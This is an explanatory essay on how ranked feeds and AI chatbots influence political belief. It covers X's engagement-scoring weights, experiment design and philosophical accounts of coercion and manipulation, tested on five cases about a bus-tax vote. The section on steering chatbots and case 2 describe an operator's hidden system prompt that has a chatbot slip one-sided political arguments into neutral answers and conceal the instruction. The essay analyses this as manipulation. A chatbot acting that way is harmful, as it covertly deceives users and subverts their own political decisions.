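# Persuasion, manipulation and coercion: how algorithms influence political belief

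## Kinds of influence, ranked feeds and chatbots

Algorithmic influence on political belief is the effect software has on people's political views when it selects, orders or writes what they read. Social media platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok show each user a ranked feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm chooses and orders, usually by how likely that user is to react to them. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT write their own answers to questions about candidates and laws. Social scientists try to measure how much feeds and chatbots change people's opinions, while philosophers and lawyers argue about whether to call this influence persuasion, manipulation, propaganda or coercion.

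The label matters because influence is not wrong in itself. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns a driver about an obstacle in the road. The passenger influences the driver and does nothing wrong. A politician who convinces people to vote for her also influences them, and this kind of influence is central to democracy. Anyone who objects to a feed or a chatbot therefore has to point to something wrong with how it influences people.

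### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers commonly sort influence into three kinds, and one medical example can illustrate all of them. A patient needs a drug but does not want to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells this example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The doctor might explain what the drug does and what will probably happen without it, then let the patient decide. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by offering reasons they can examine and reject.

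Or the doctor might coerce him, for instance by threatening to stop treating him altogether. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make their options worse, so much worse that nobody could reasonably expect them to refuse. (Worse than what? Theories of coercion have to settle that, and they disagree.)

In a case between these two, the doctor might let the patient see that she will be upset if he refuses the drug. He finds her intimidating and still doubts that the drug is his best option. He could refuse without disaster, but it would be awkward, so he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King class this as manipulation.

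Manipulation is the disputed term of the three. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) thinks it fairly easy to give a rough account of coercion and of rational persuasion, but calls manipulation "more elusive". As a working description, it is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, and making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on yours. One of many political examples, which Noggle discusses, is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential race. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war.

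The space between argument and threat also contains a lot of harmless influence. People dress up for job interviews, which tells the employer very little about how they usually look. Health campaigns show graphic pictures of what smoking does, often to smokers who already know the facts. If all of this counted as manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, reasoned argument would be the only decent way to influence anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people would accept that conclusion. A theory of manipulation therefore has to separate the wrongful influence in this middle ground from the harmless kind. Some philosophers look for influence that is hidden from its target, and others look for a careless or faulty use of reasons.

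The word "manipulation" also covers tactics that change nobody's mind. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on what a person believes, wants or feels, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances. Redrawing electoral districts to waste opponents' votes is situational, because it gets a party what it wants without changing anyone's opinion. Feeds and chatbots matter to political belief mainly through the psychological kind.

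Propaganda is organised communication meant to influence a mass audience for a political end. It can involve persuasion, manipulation and coercion, because a propagandist can use arguments, tricks and threats. Accounts differ on what, if anything, makes it defective.

### How a ranked feed works

The older design, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter, now called X, worked almost entirely this way, with reposts mixed in, until it began ranking posts in 2016. X is the easiest platform to use as an example because it has published much of its code.

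The process starts by gathering candidate posts. According to X's documentation for its "For You" feed (X, 2026), one part of the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what she has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

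A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, click on or linger over each remaining post, and how likely she is to mute its author or report it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the model bases these estimates on how people with similar habits responded to similar posts. It relies mainly on records of past behaviour. Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day generates more than half a million data points over four years.

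The system then turns the predictions into a single score. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X released its working weights for ranking posts in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to share it elsewhere and −234 for a report to the moderators. X clarified the next day that the weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not totals across all viewers, after some readers concluded that one angry user could cancel 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would have little effect on the ranking without a very large weight.

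An example with invented probabilities shows how the formula works. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a calm explainer about a tax proposal and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. With X's August weights, the explainer scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An angry post on the same subject has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 and ranks above the explainer. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that the user reports the angry post, its score drops by 0.234 to about 0.09, and the explainer ranks higher.

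Finally, the system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments. X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen, and it inserts advertisements.

The weights change, so a finding about "the algorithm" applies to the version running at the time of the study. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in Twitter's 2023 code. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as five. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the releases, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by December 2026.

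X's list of predicted actions has no entry for whether a post is true, which party it helps, or whether the user is glad to have read it. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson and colleagues explain that platforms use likes, comments or viewing time as stand-ins for enjoyment, which is much harder to measure. These stand-ins do not always reflect what users enjoy. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them.

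A feed can therefore lean to one political side without anybody intending it, if that side's posts happen to draw more replies. This is hard to describe in ordinary moral terms, which usually depend on what the influencer intended. Cardiff University's post suggests looking instead at what the system optimises for. If a video recommender maximises time on the site, the way it affects people is not accidental, even where no person intended the particular effect.

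But people can also skew what a feed shows on purpose. Leaked TikTok documents, quoted by Edelson and colleagues, describe "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into users' feeds until they reach a target number of views. Platforms can also demote posts, and the effects can be disproportionate. In Narayanan's simulation, cutting the chance that users saw a post by 10 per cent hardly changed its reach, while a cut of 20 per cent reduced its reach tenfold. Neither heating nor demotion is easy to detect from outside. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* records repeated accusations that X's owner, Elon Musk, has raised his own reach and that of accounts close to him, and notes that many conservatives suspected the platform of limiting their reach under its earlier management. According to the paper, publishing part of the code is unlikely to settle such arguments.

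### How an operator steers a chatbot

A feed picks among posts that other people wrote. A chatbot produces the words itself, so its operator has more to adjust.

Developers can adjust a chatbot more deeply through training. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers train the model further to behave like an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and having people or other models score its attempts. The training process then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Whoever writes the scoring instructions therefore influences how the chatbot talks about politics. If the raters mark down answers that criticise a certain policy, the model will criticise it less in every user's conversations, and nothing on the screen will show that this has happened. It can also happen by mistake, when the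 raters share a leaning that nobody checked for.

An operator can adjust a chatbot more quickly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see. The software places this text before the user's first message, and the model bases its reply on both. Most system prompts do mundane things, such as setting the tone or telling a shop's chatbot to stick to questions about orders. An operator could just as easily add a sentence telling the model to mention the advantages of a certain law whenever the subject comes up, and to keep quiet about the instruction. Retraining a model takes money and expertise, whereas changing a system prompt takes a minute, and even a company that rents its model from another developer can do it. Developers train some models to refuse certain instructions, and models sometimes reveal hidden ones, so compliance is not guaranteed.

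Users also influence what chatbots say. Someone who asks for the best case against a law will usually get it and will know why the answer is one-sided.

### How to read the experiments

Researchers run randomised experiments to test whether any of this changes people's minds. They randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the message, chatbot or altered feed, or to a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of an effect.

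Researchers often report that difference in percentage points. If 50 per cent of the control group supports a policy and 53 per cent of the treatment group does, the effect is 3 percentage points. (It is also a 6 per cent increase, which sounds bigger and describes the same result.)

When people answer on a scale, researchers often measure effects in standard deviations (SD) instead, which compare the change with how widely answers normally vary. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. It would move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 54 per cent of it, which is small by the usual conventions. But on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, 0.1 SD is 5 percentage points, and many referendums have been decided by smaller margins.

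A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the 3-point effect above runs from roughly −1.4 to +7.4 points. It includes zero, so the treatment may have had no effect. But the effect may also have been 7 points, so people who report such a result as "no effect" have misread it. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between about 1.6 and 4.4 points.

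The setting of a study matters as much as the arithmetic. In a survey experiment, paid participants read a message or talk to a chatbot and then answer questions about it, often within minutes. They concentrate because they are paid to. A field experiment randomises what people see while they use a service in ordinary life, for example by switching some users to a chronological feed for several weeks. Those people skim, get distracted and hear about politics from many other sources. Survey experiments are good at showing how a message can affect someone who takes it in, but much worse at showing how it affects someone who is half-reading. Field experiments come closer to showing the latter, but they are harder to arrange, and their results apply only to the conditions they compare. A study that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one cannot show the effect of having no social media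 at all.

### Five cases

The five cases below compare kinds of influence, not how far each one moves someone. In every case, the same voter is undecided about a local ballot measure that would raise the sales tax to pay for more buses, and only the way the influence reaches her changes. She uses a chatbot and has an account on a large social media platform.

1. She asks the chatbot to argue for the measure, and it does. She knows that she asked for one side.

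2. She asks the chatbot how the tax would work. Its operator has secretly told it, in the system prompt, to slip in arguments for the measure wherever they fit. The arguments could be word for word the ones in case 1.

3. She scrolls through a feed that the platform ranks for engagement. Posts in favour of the measure happen to draw more replies from people like her, so she sees far more of them than posts against it. Nobody at the platform planned this.

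4. The platform's owner wants the measure to pass and has engineers raise the score of every post that supports it. The platform does not tell its users. Her screen could show the same posts, in the same order, as in case 3.

5. The platform tells her that she will lose her account unless she posts in support of the measure. It demands only the post, and she can go on thinking whatever she likes about the buses.

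## Coercion: threats, pressure and whether belief can be forced

Only case 5 contains an open threat, that the user will lose their account unless they post in support of the bus measure. Most philosophers who write about coercion would start with that case, because for half a century they have mostly treated coercion as a matter of threats. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" established this approach, and nearly everyone who has written on the subject since has built on it or disputed it.

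### Threats and baselines

In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's analysis has six conditions. One party, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if:

- P wants to keep Q from doing something;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it;
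- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q does not do it;
- part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Case 5 fits this form if the act the platform wants to prevent is the voter's silence. The platform tells her that she will lose her account if she keeps quiet, it can plainly carry this out, and she posts, partly to save the account. If she refuses and loses the account, then on Nozick's analysis the platform has only tried to coerce her. Most theorists agree, though Grant Lamond and some others define coercion by what the coercer does, whether or not it works.

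These conditions do not separate threats from ordinary trade. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but a drug company that said the same thing to a dying patient could be making an offer. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than the baseline, which is the situation the proposal is compared with. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, so refusing leaves her worse off. The travel agent's customer loses nothing by refusing, because he would not normally get a free holiday.

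The voter in case 5 would normally keep her account if she said nothing about buses, so the platform is threatening her. But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick invented an example in which the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the beating was coming anyway, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

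A small change to case 5 raises the same problem. Suppose the platform has already decided to close every account in the voter's town to save money, and then tells her that she can keep hers if she posts in favour of the measure. Compared with what was going to happen, this is an offer. Whether it is also a threat depends on whether she has any claim to the account, and merely wanting one does not give her a claim. (Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences settle every case. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on his proposal a power company would be coercing them whenever it threatened to cut off people who do not pay.)

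Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion uses the moral baseline throughout. On his test, coercion requires a threat to leave someone worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. The threat must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the second requirement with a threat to trample someone's flowers unless he kills a person. The threat is wrongful but doesn't meet the requirement, because it would be wrong to kill someone to save the flowers.

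Case 5 may not involve a threat in Wertheimer's sense, because a private company does not obviously owe anyone an account, and closing one may violate no right. One reply is that the platform may have promised to keep open the accounts of people who follow its rules. Another is that the wrong lies in making the account depend on the post. Kiener explains that some theorists treat blackmail this way. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but threatening to report it unless the culprit joins a clinical trial puts improper pressure on him. Likewise, a company could be free to close accounts but still be wrong to demand political endorsements in exchange for keeping them open.

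Whether the voter has a reasonable alternative depends on how much she relies on the platform. If she sells cakes there and most of her customers know her only through it, nobody could reasonably expect her to give that up over one post about buses. If she logs in twice a year to look at her cousin's holiday pictures, she can refuse and lose very little, so the platform has threatened her without coercing her. It may still have wronged her, and some theorists have given up on a single concept of coercion for reasons like this. Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's window can be wrongful interference but still be far too weak to excuse that person for killing someone to avoid it.

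Other theorists deny that coercion has to involve a wrong. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, and to be right to do so. David Zimmerman therefore compares a threat with what would otherwise have happened, and judges whether it is wrong only afterwards. On his approach, the original case 5 contains a threat even if the voter has no right to her account.

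### A scale of pressure or a difference in kind

A rival view classifies influence by how much pressure it applies. Joel Feinberg arranged ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force", with compulsion at one end, simple requests at the other, and coercion, manipulation and persuasion in between. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug because he finds it awkward to upset his doctor. His case belongs somewhere in the middle. On this view, manipulation gradually becomes coercion as the pressure rises, and a feed that applied enough pressure could in principle be coercive.

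Feinberg judged coercion by the pressure a person is under, without using a baseline. He accepted that even an offer can coerce, as when a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. More oddly, his account implies that someone terrified of a pat on the back would count as coerced by a threat to give him one.

In Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to placing manipulation on a scale between persuasion and coercion, because people disagree about what both terms mean. Psychologists use "persuasion" for influence in general, while philosophers tend to keep it for reasoned argument, and the meaning of "coercion" is no more settled. Placing manipulation between the two therefore does little to identify it, especially since much of what lies between them is not manipulation.

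Case 2 poses a different problem for the scale. The chatbot's hidden instruction puts no pressure on the voter. She does not feel pushed, and she would lose nothing by remaining unconvinced. If manipulation were a mild form of coercion, case 2 should not come close to counting as manipulation, yet secret instructions like this one are what make people suspect it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew the line elsewhere, arguing that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves those options intact and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation). If Raz is right, manipulation never becomes coercion, however much of it there is. In case 5, the platform takes away the voter's option of keeping her account while staying quiet. In cases 2, 3 and 4, she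 can still vote either way without any new penalty, so any fault must lie in how she reaches her decision.

Raz's contrast works less well for social pressure. Sulking is a standard example of manipulation, yet a friend who threatens to sulk for a week makes one option slightly worse, as does the disappointed doctor. Both look like threats that seem too small to be coercion. The scale captures this, but it is a poor guide to influence that works through what people see and believe, which is how a ranked feed mostly affects its readers.

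### Changing a mind and changing a situation

But a ranking changes what people see, which is part of their situation. Noggle illustrates his distinction between psychological and situational manipulation with a story that the philosopher Joel Rudinow published in 1978. A man called Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away. Smith warns the officer that he will climb the water tower and make a scene, and then does so. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, and the clinic admits him. Smith changed the minds of the police, who now believed that he might kill himself. He didn't need to convince the admitting officer that he belonged in the clinic, because he had left the officer no workable alternative to admitting him.

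William Riker, a political scientist, described the political version as "structuring the world so you can win". Legislators do this when they attach a wrecking amendment that makes a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down.

A ranking changes which posts the voter sees, and that may change her mind. She can still vote yes or no, search for the case against the measure or read a newspaper. Searching takes effort, and she has little reason to look for arguments she does not know she is missing, but nobody penalizes her for looking. The political theorist Alan Ware counted withholding information as a way of "structuring" someone's alternatives. Noggle takes this to mean that the manipulator influences how the person chooses without changing the options themselves. That seems a fair description of what happens to the voter in case 4.

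A change to the scoring that works on readers' minds can also change the situation of the people who write the posts. A shopkeeper who posts against the measure while the engineers in case 4 are raising the score of every post in favour might reach 30 neighbours today, down from 500 yesterday. The engineers have reduced what he can do without trying to change his mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* makes a similar point about features such as quote-posts and private messages: a platform's architecture "dictates your options for communication". If the shopkeeper notices the pattern, he may drop the subject and post about football, because a different choice now makes sense for him, as it did for the clinic's admitting officer.

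### Can anyone be forced to believe something?

The platform in case 5 asks only for the voter's post, not her belief. John Locke would have said that it could not have forced her to believe anyway. His *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) opposed governments that used force to bring people to the true religion. Locke argued that a ruler has only outward force, while true religion consists of inward conviction, which nothing outward can compel. Mack's *Locke on Toleration* quotes his list of methods that fail: confiscation, imprisonment and torments. A threat gives people a reason to say something, or to attend a particular church, but no evidence that what they say is true. The voter in case 5 learns from the threat that the platform wants the measure to pass, but nothing about whether the buses are worth the tax.

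The argument that belief cannot be forced relies on the fact that people cannot believe things at will. In a piece for Oxford University Press, the Locke scholar Nicholas Jolley imagines an unbeliever who protests that belief is more like falling in love than switching on a light. Jolley does not think this settles the matter, because people can control their beliefs indirectly, by doing things that will lead them to believe.

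Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, had used much the same point to defend force in 1690. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*, he granted that force cannot convince anyone by itself, but argued that it can help "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He thought most people needed this help because they take their religion from their upbringing or from people they admire, study only their own side of the controversy, and grow angry with anyone who proposes a fair look at the other. For such people he recommended "Thorns and Briars", penalties just unpleasant enough to make them listen. He ruled out burning and maiming, partly because he thought cruelty turns people against the religion that uses it.

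Force can also work by keeping people away from arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* sets out Proast's case that a ruler can stop people from hearing or reading things that would lead them astray. This part of Proast's reply matters most for feeds. Jeremy Waldron restated the objection in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), calling Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". Nobody can decide to believe something, but people do decide what to read and whom to listen to, and threats can change those decisions. Locke's argument also gives a ruler who persecutes for some other purpose, such as keeping the peace, no reason to stop.

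Locke's defenders have several answers. David Wootton argues that rulers seek power rather than truth, so trusting them with people's religion would be irrational. Richard Vernon argues that people want to hold the right beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not consent to a system in which force helps to decide what they believe. Both are good reasons to object to what the owner does in case 4, but neither shows that it would fail. Susan Mendus does try to defend the claim that force fails. She says a brainwashed person may sincerely state a belief that isn't genuine, and that coerced beliefs may have the same defect. Her argument fits brainwashing better than one-sided reading. Someone who has read thirty sensible posts in favour of a bus tax and none against can still genuinely believe in it.

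(The whole dispute may give this argument more weight than Locke did. Stanton (2006), in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, argues that Locke took the failure of force for granted. His main aim was to show that force was unnecessary, because people could find out for themselves what God wanted of them.)

Case 4 resembles the scheme that Proast defended, because the owner controls what the voter reads and may change what she believes by doing so. But when a state bans a book, it threatens people. The printer stops printing and the reader hands over her copy because they fear a penalty, and any change in belief comes later. In case 4 nobody faces a penalty. The platform already decides what appears on the screen, so it does not need to threaten anyone. Proast and Waldron give good reason to think that coercion can lead to belief, but it does not follow that everything that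 shapes belief by the same route is coercion. If a government threatened the platform to make it change the ranking, the government would be coercing the platform rather than the voter.

Even case 5 could affect beliefs indirectly. In *Epistemic Coercion*, Turner (2024) suggests that people compelled to repeat a statement may come to believe it, because that is more comfortable than saying what they do not think. A single post about buses is a very weak form of this pressure. The effect on the voter's friends could be larger. If thousands of users comply with the same demand, their friends will see many apparent supporters and conclude that the measure is popular. Turner regards creating this appearance of consensus as coercive in itself. It seems more accurate to say that the platform has coerced the people who post and misled those who read the posts.

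### Dependence and fear

Turner would call ordinary feeds coercive too. He treats algorithmic curation as similar to censorship because it deprives people of information and makes some opinions look normal and others disreputable. On his view, coercion does not require a threat. Someone closer to Nozick can still argue that feeds are coercive, starting from how much people depend on a dominant platform.

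Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance, but has also been preventing anyone from building a boat. Although the job would improve the person's situation, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares it with where the person would be without the employer's interference. Joan McGregor looks at bargaining power instead of a baseline for comparison. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it takes advantage of that party's dependence and of its own influence over whether the weaker party suffers serious harm, such as losing their health or security.

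Suppose a voter's town does everything on one platform, from school notices to cake orders. Users must accept the platform's ranked feed or leave, and the platform makes it hard for them to take their contacts to a competitor. This is at least a little like coercion, because the platform itself makes it harder for users to refuse the feed.

But this can at most force her to keep an account and scroll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the coercion on Zimmerman's island seems to lie in keeping the worker there, not in the job offer. Any coercion by the platform would likewise lie in keeping her on it. She can think what she likes about the sales tax without risking her account, and she can read about it elsewhere. Few users would lose anything as serious as their health or security by leaving, though someone whose whole income comes through the platform has a stronger complaint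 than most.

Fear of other people has long been seen as a kind of coercion. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", and thought that shutting people out of earning a living could control them as effectively as imprisoning them. A ranking algorithm can make it riskier to express an unpopular opinion. X's formula favours replies over likes, so a post that provokes a crowd can reach more people than one that readers quietly approve of. Someone who has seen a neighbour face that kind of reaction may well decide to keep their own opinions private. Kiener describes a debate among philosophers over whether milder pressure, such as a family's expectations, can coerce someone into donating a kidney.

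Mill himself wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions" and instead leads people to disguise them. So the fear changes what the voter posts, and it affects other people's beliefs only because they no longer hear from her. It is also hard to say who is doing the coercing. According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that coercion requires a person or group, which rules out a scoring formula, though an organised mob might qualify. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) raises the same difficulty about manipulation, since many cases of algorithmic curation involve no identifiable manipulative intention. Nozick's conditions for coercion are stricter still, because they also require the coercer to tell the target what will happen if she does not comply.

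Using the word "coercion" this broadly erases distinctions that people need. Turner counts peer review in science as coercive, and he calls epistemic coercion ubiquitous partly because everyone who persuades has to select some facts and leave out others. By that standard, the chatbot in case 1 coerces the voter when it gives her the one-sided argument she asked for. Nobody could then use the word to explain what is worse about case 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation, but it does so by stipulation, which gives a follower of Mill no reason to exclude them too.

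Calling something coercion also has consequences for consent and blame. A contract signed under a serious threat is not binding. If feeds coerced people into their political views, the votes based on those views would be open to the same challenge, and the losing side in any close election could demand a rerun. Control over what people can know is worrying whatever one calls it, as Turner might reply, but unaccountable power can be objectionable without being coercive.

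Secret suppression is also hard to call coercion, because a threat works only on people who know about it. A platform threatens everyone who might post against the measure if it announces that such posts will reach nobody. If it hides the posts without saying so, it threatens no one, even though the writers lose just as many readers and have less chance to protest.

### Verdict on the five cases

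On this view, neither case 1 nor case 2 involves coercion. In case 1, the voter asked for the argument and can reject it without losing anything. In case 2, the operator has deceived her about what kind of answer she is getting, but has not attached a new penalty to any of her choices.

In case 3 there is no threat and nobody who might be making one. If she expects a pile-on for posting against the measure, other users may be pressuring her to keep quiet, but that is different from the effect of reading the feed. In case 4 somebody has a plan, but he does not coerce her, because he attaches no penalty to anything she might read, think or do. The measure's opponents lose part of their audience, but he has not threatened them either, because he has not told them about his plan.

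Case 5 is coercion if the voter gives in and the account matters so much to her that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. For Wertheimer, the platform must also be threatening to treat her worse than it ought to. If she could easily do without the account, the platform has threatened her without coercing her. Either way, the threat can get only a post from her, and she may still vote against the buses.

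## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

The owner in case 4 threatens nobody, but he keeps his plan secret, and many people would call it manipulation for that reason. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, develop this reaction into a theory that manipulation is hidden influence. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, had already held that someone is a victim of manipulation only if he does not know, or does not understand, how another person is affecting his choices.

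### What counts as hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum spell out the definition in a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). An influence is covert if its target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. It is manipulation if somebody intends it to be covert. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people decide, and often tailor their approach to one person, but the longer article treats these as methods that are not essential to manipulation.

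A manipulator does not have to lie. He can mention a true fact when his listener will give it too much weight, or exploit the listener's mood. The hidden instruction in case 2 can therefore be manipulative even if every argument the chatbot gives is accurate.

On this view, a hidden influence counts as manipulation only if it works. Susser and colleagues compare manipulation to deception, which, unlike lying, requires that someone believe the lie. Since it is hard to prove that a hidden influence changed a particular person's mind, they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. If the voter in case 2 ignores the chatbot's arguments, its operator has used a manipulative practice but has not manipulated her.

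### How concealment takes over a decision

Someone who gives in to a threat still makes her own decision. The voter in case 5 can explain that she posted about buses because she wanted to keep her account. The voter in case 4 would give traffic and the price of fuel as her reasons, and would leave out the owner because she does not know that he influenced her.

Susser and colleagues think that this gap causes the harm. Because nobody decides anything free of outside influence, they borrow Joseph Raz's idea that people are at most part authors of their lives. Someone who knows that a friend wants her to do something can weigh that fact with everything else, and discount the friend's advice if she likes. She cannot do this with an influence she cannot see, so the manipulator has made part of the decision for her.

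Susser and colleagues illustrate the point with two stories about a martini lover who should not drink. In one, her friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knows what they are doing, so the decision is her own, even though it is a bad one. In the other, different friends secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober, which she herself thinks is better. Susser and colleagues say that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated her.

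Manipulation therefore harms the way the target makes decisions, even if she ends up better off or would have made the same choice anyway. They accept that manipulation can be justified, for example to rescue someone from a kidnapper, but insist that it always harms the target in some way. In politics the harm extends beyond the target, because elections are supposed to reflect decisions that voters made for themselves. Noggle likewise observes that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which a democratic government's legitimacy depends.

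### Why digital services make it easier

In 1978 Joel Rudinow thought that few people knew many others well enough to play on their weaknesses, because people hide their weaknesses even from themselves. Susser and colleagues argue that profiling has removed this limit. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

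Personalisation lets a service act on what it has learned. A billboard shows every driver the same picture, whereas an app can show each user something different, choose when to show it, and adjust it based on the response. Users also stop noticing the technology. Susser and colleagues compare it to a pair of glasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing.

Their main political example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to hold personality profiles of about 220 million American voters. It is unknown how well its methods worked, and Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, point out that the boasts came from a company with a product to sell. They also note that propaganda has often swayed large crowds without personalisation. The owner in case 4 doesn't need profiles either, because he can boost the same posts for everybody.

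### What is hidden in each case

A warning that someone is manipulating you is of little use by itself. Susser and colleagues say you would also need to know who is doing it, how, and why. So a manipulator might hide the influence itself, how it works, who is behind it, or why they are doing it.

| Case | Influence | Mechanism | Author | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument she asked for | Open | Open | Open | Open |
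| 2. Secret instruction to the chatbot | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 3. Feed ranked for engagement | Hidden | Partly hidden | Nobody chose the slant | None concerning the measure |
| 4. Owner's secret boost | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 5. Threat to close the account | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The voter in case 2 can read every word the chatbot writes, but she takes it for an explanation of a tax and doesn't know anybody is trying to win her over. This is manipulation if it affects her view, and so is case 4, but cases 1 and 5 are not.

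Case 3 is harder. The voter may know that her feed favours posts that get replies, but she cannot see that it leans towards the measure, and reading X's published weights would not tell her which opposing posts she missed. On Susser and colleagues' account, this is not manipulation, because nobody meant to hide it. They argue that people expect unseen causes to shape their experience, but do not expect anyone to meddle with their decisions. Case 3 is not manipulation under Ware's theory either. *Manipulating Manipulation* (Morriss, 1982) summarises that theory as requiring some specified person to be both causally and morally responsible for the change in what the target wants.

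Yet the voter could see identical posts in cases 3 and 4, and be equally unable to explain how she came to favour the buses. If the harm is that she cannot see what shaped her decision, she suffers it in both cases. Susser and colleagues can reply that in case 4 she is also serving someone else's plan. That is a good reason to blame the owner, but a weaker reason to think that the voter is better off in case 3.

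### Open manipulation and harmless secrets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as problems for the hidden-influence view, because people commonly call them manipulation and the target can hardly fail to notice them. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone, for example, does it openly. Klenk (2021) collects more detailed examples in *(Online) manipulation*. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

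Klenk's examples come from the internet. In one, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away angrier at the media and the left.

Susser and colleagues deny that such people are victims of manipulation. They argue that if the daughter could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could have resisted but did not, she acted on a bad reason but knew what it was. But the father has threatened nothing, or at most his own distress, which falls well outside what most theorists would call coercion. And treating a guilt trip as a bad reason puts it in the same category as a poor argument, which fails to explain why people resent it. Their shorter article suggests, more plausibly, that open guilt-trippers have often tried to hide what they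 were doing and failed. This may be true of some fathers, but it hardly fits the teenager.

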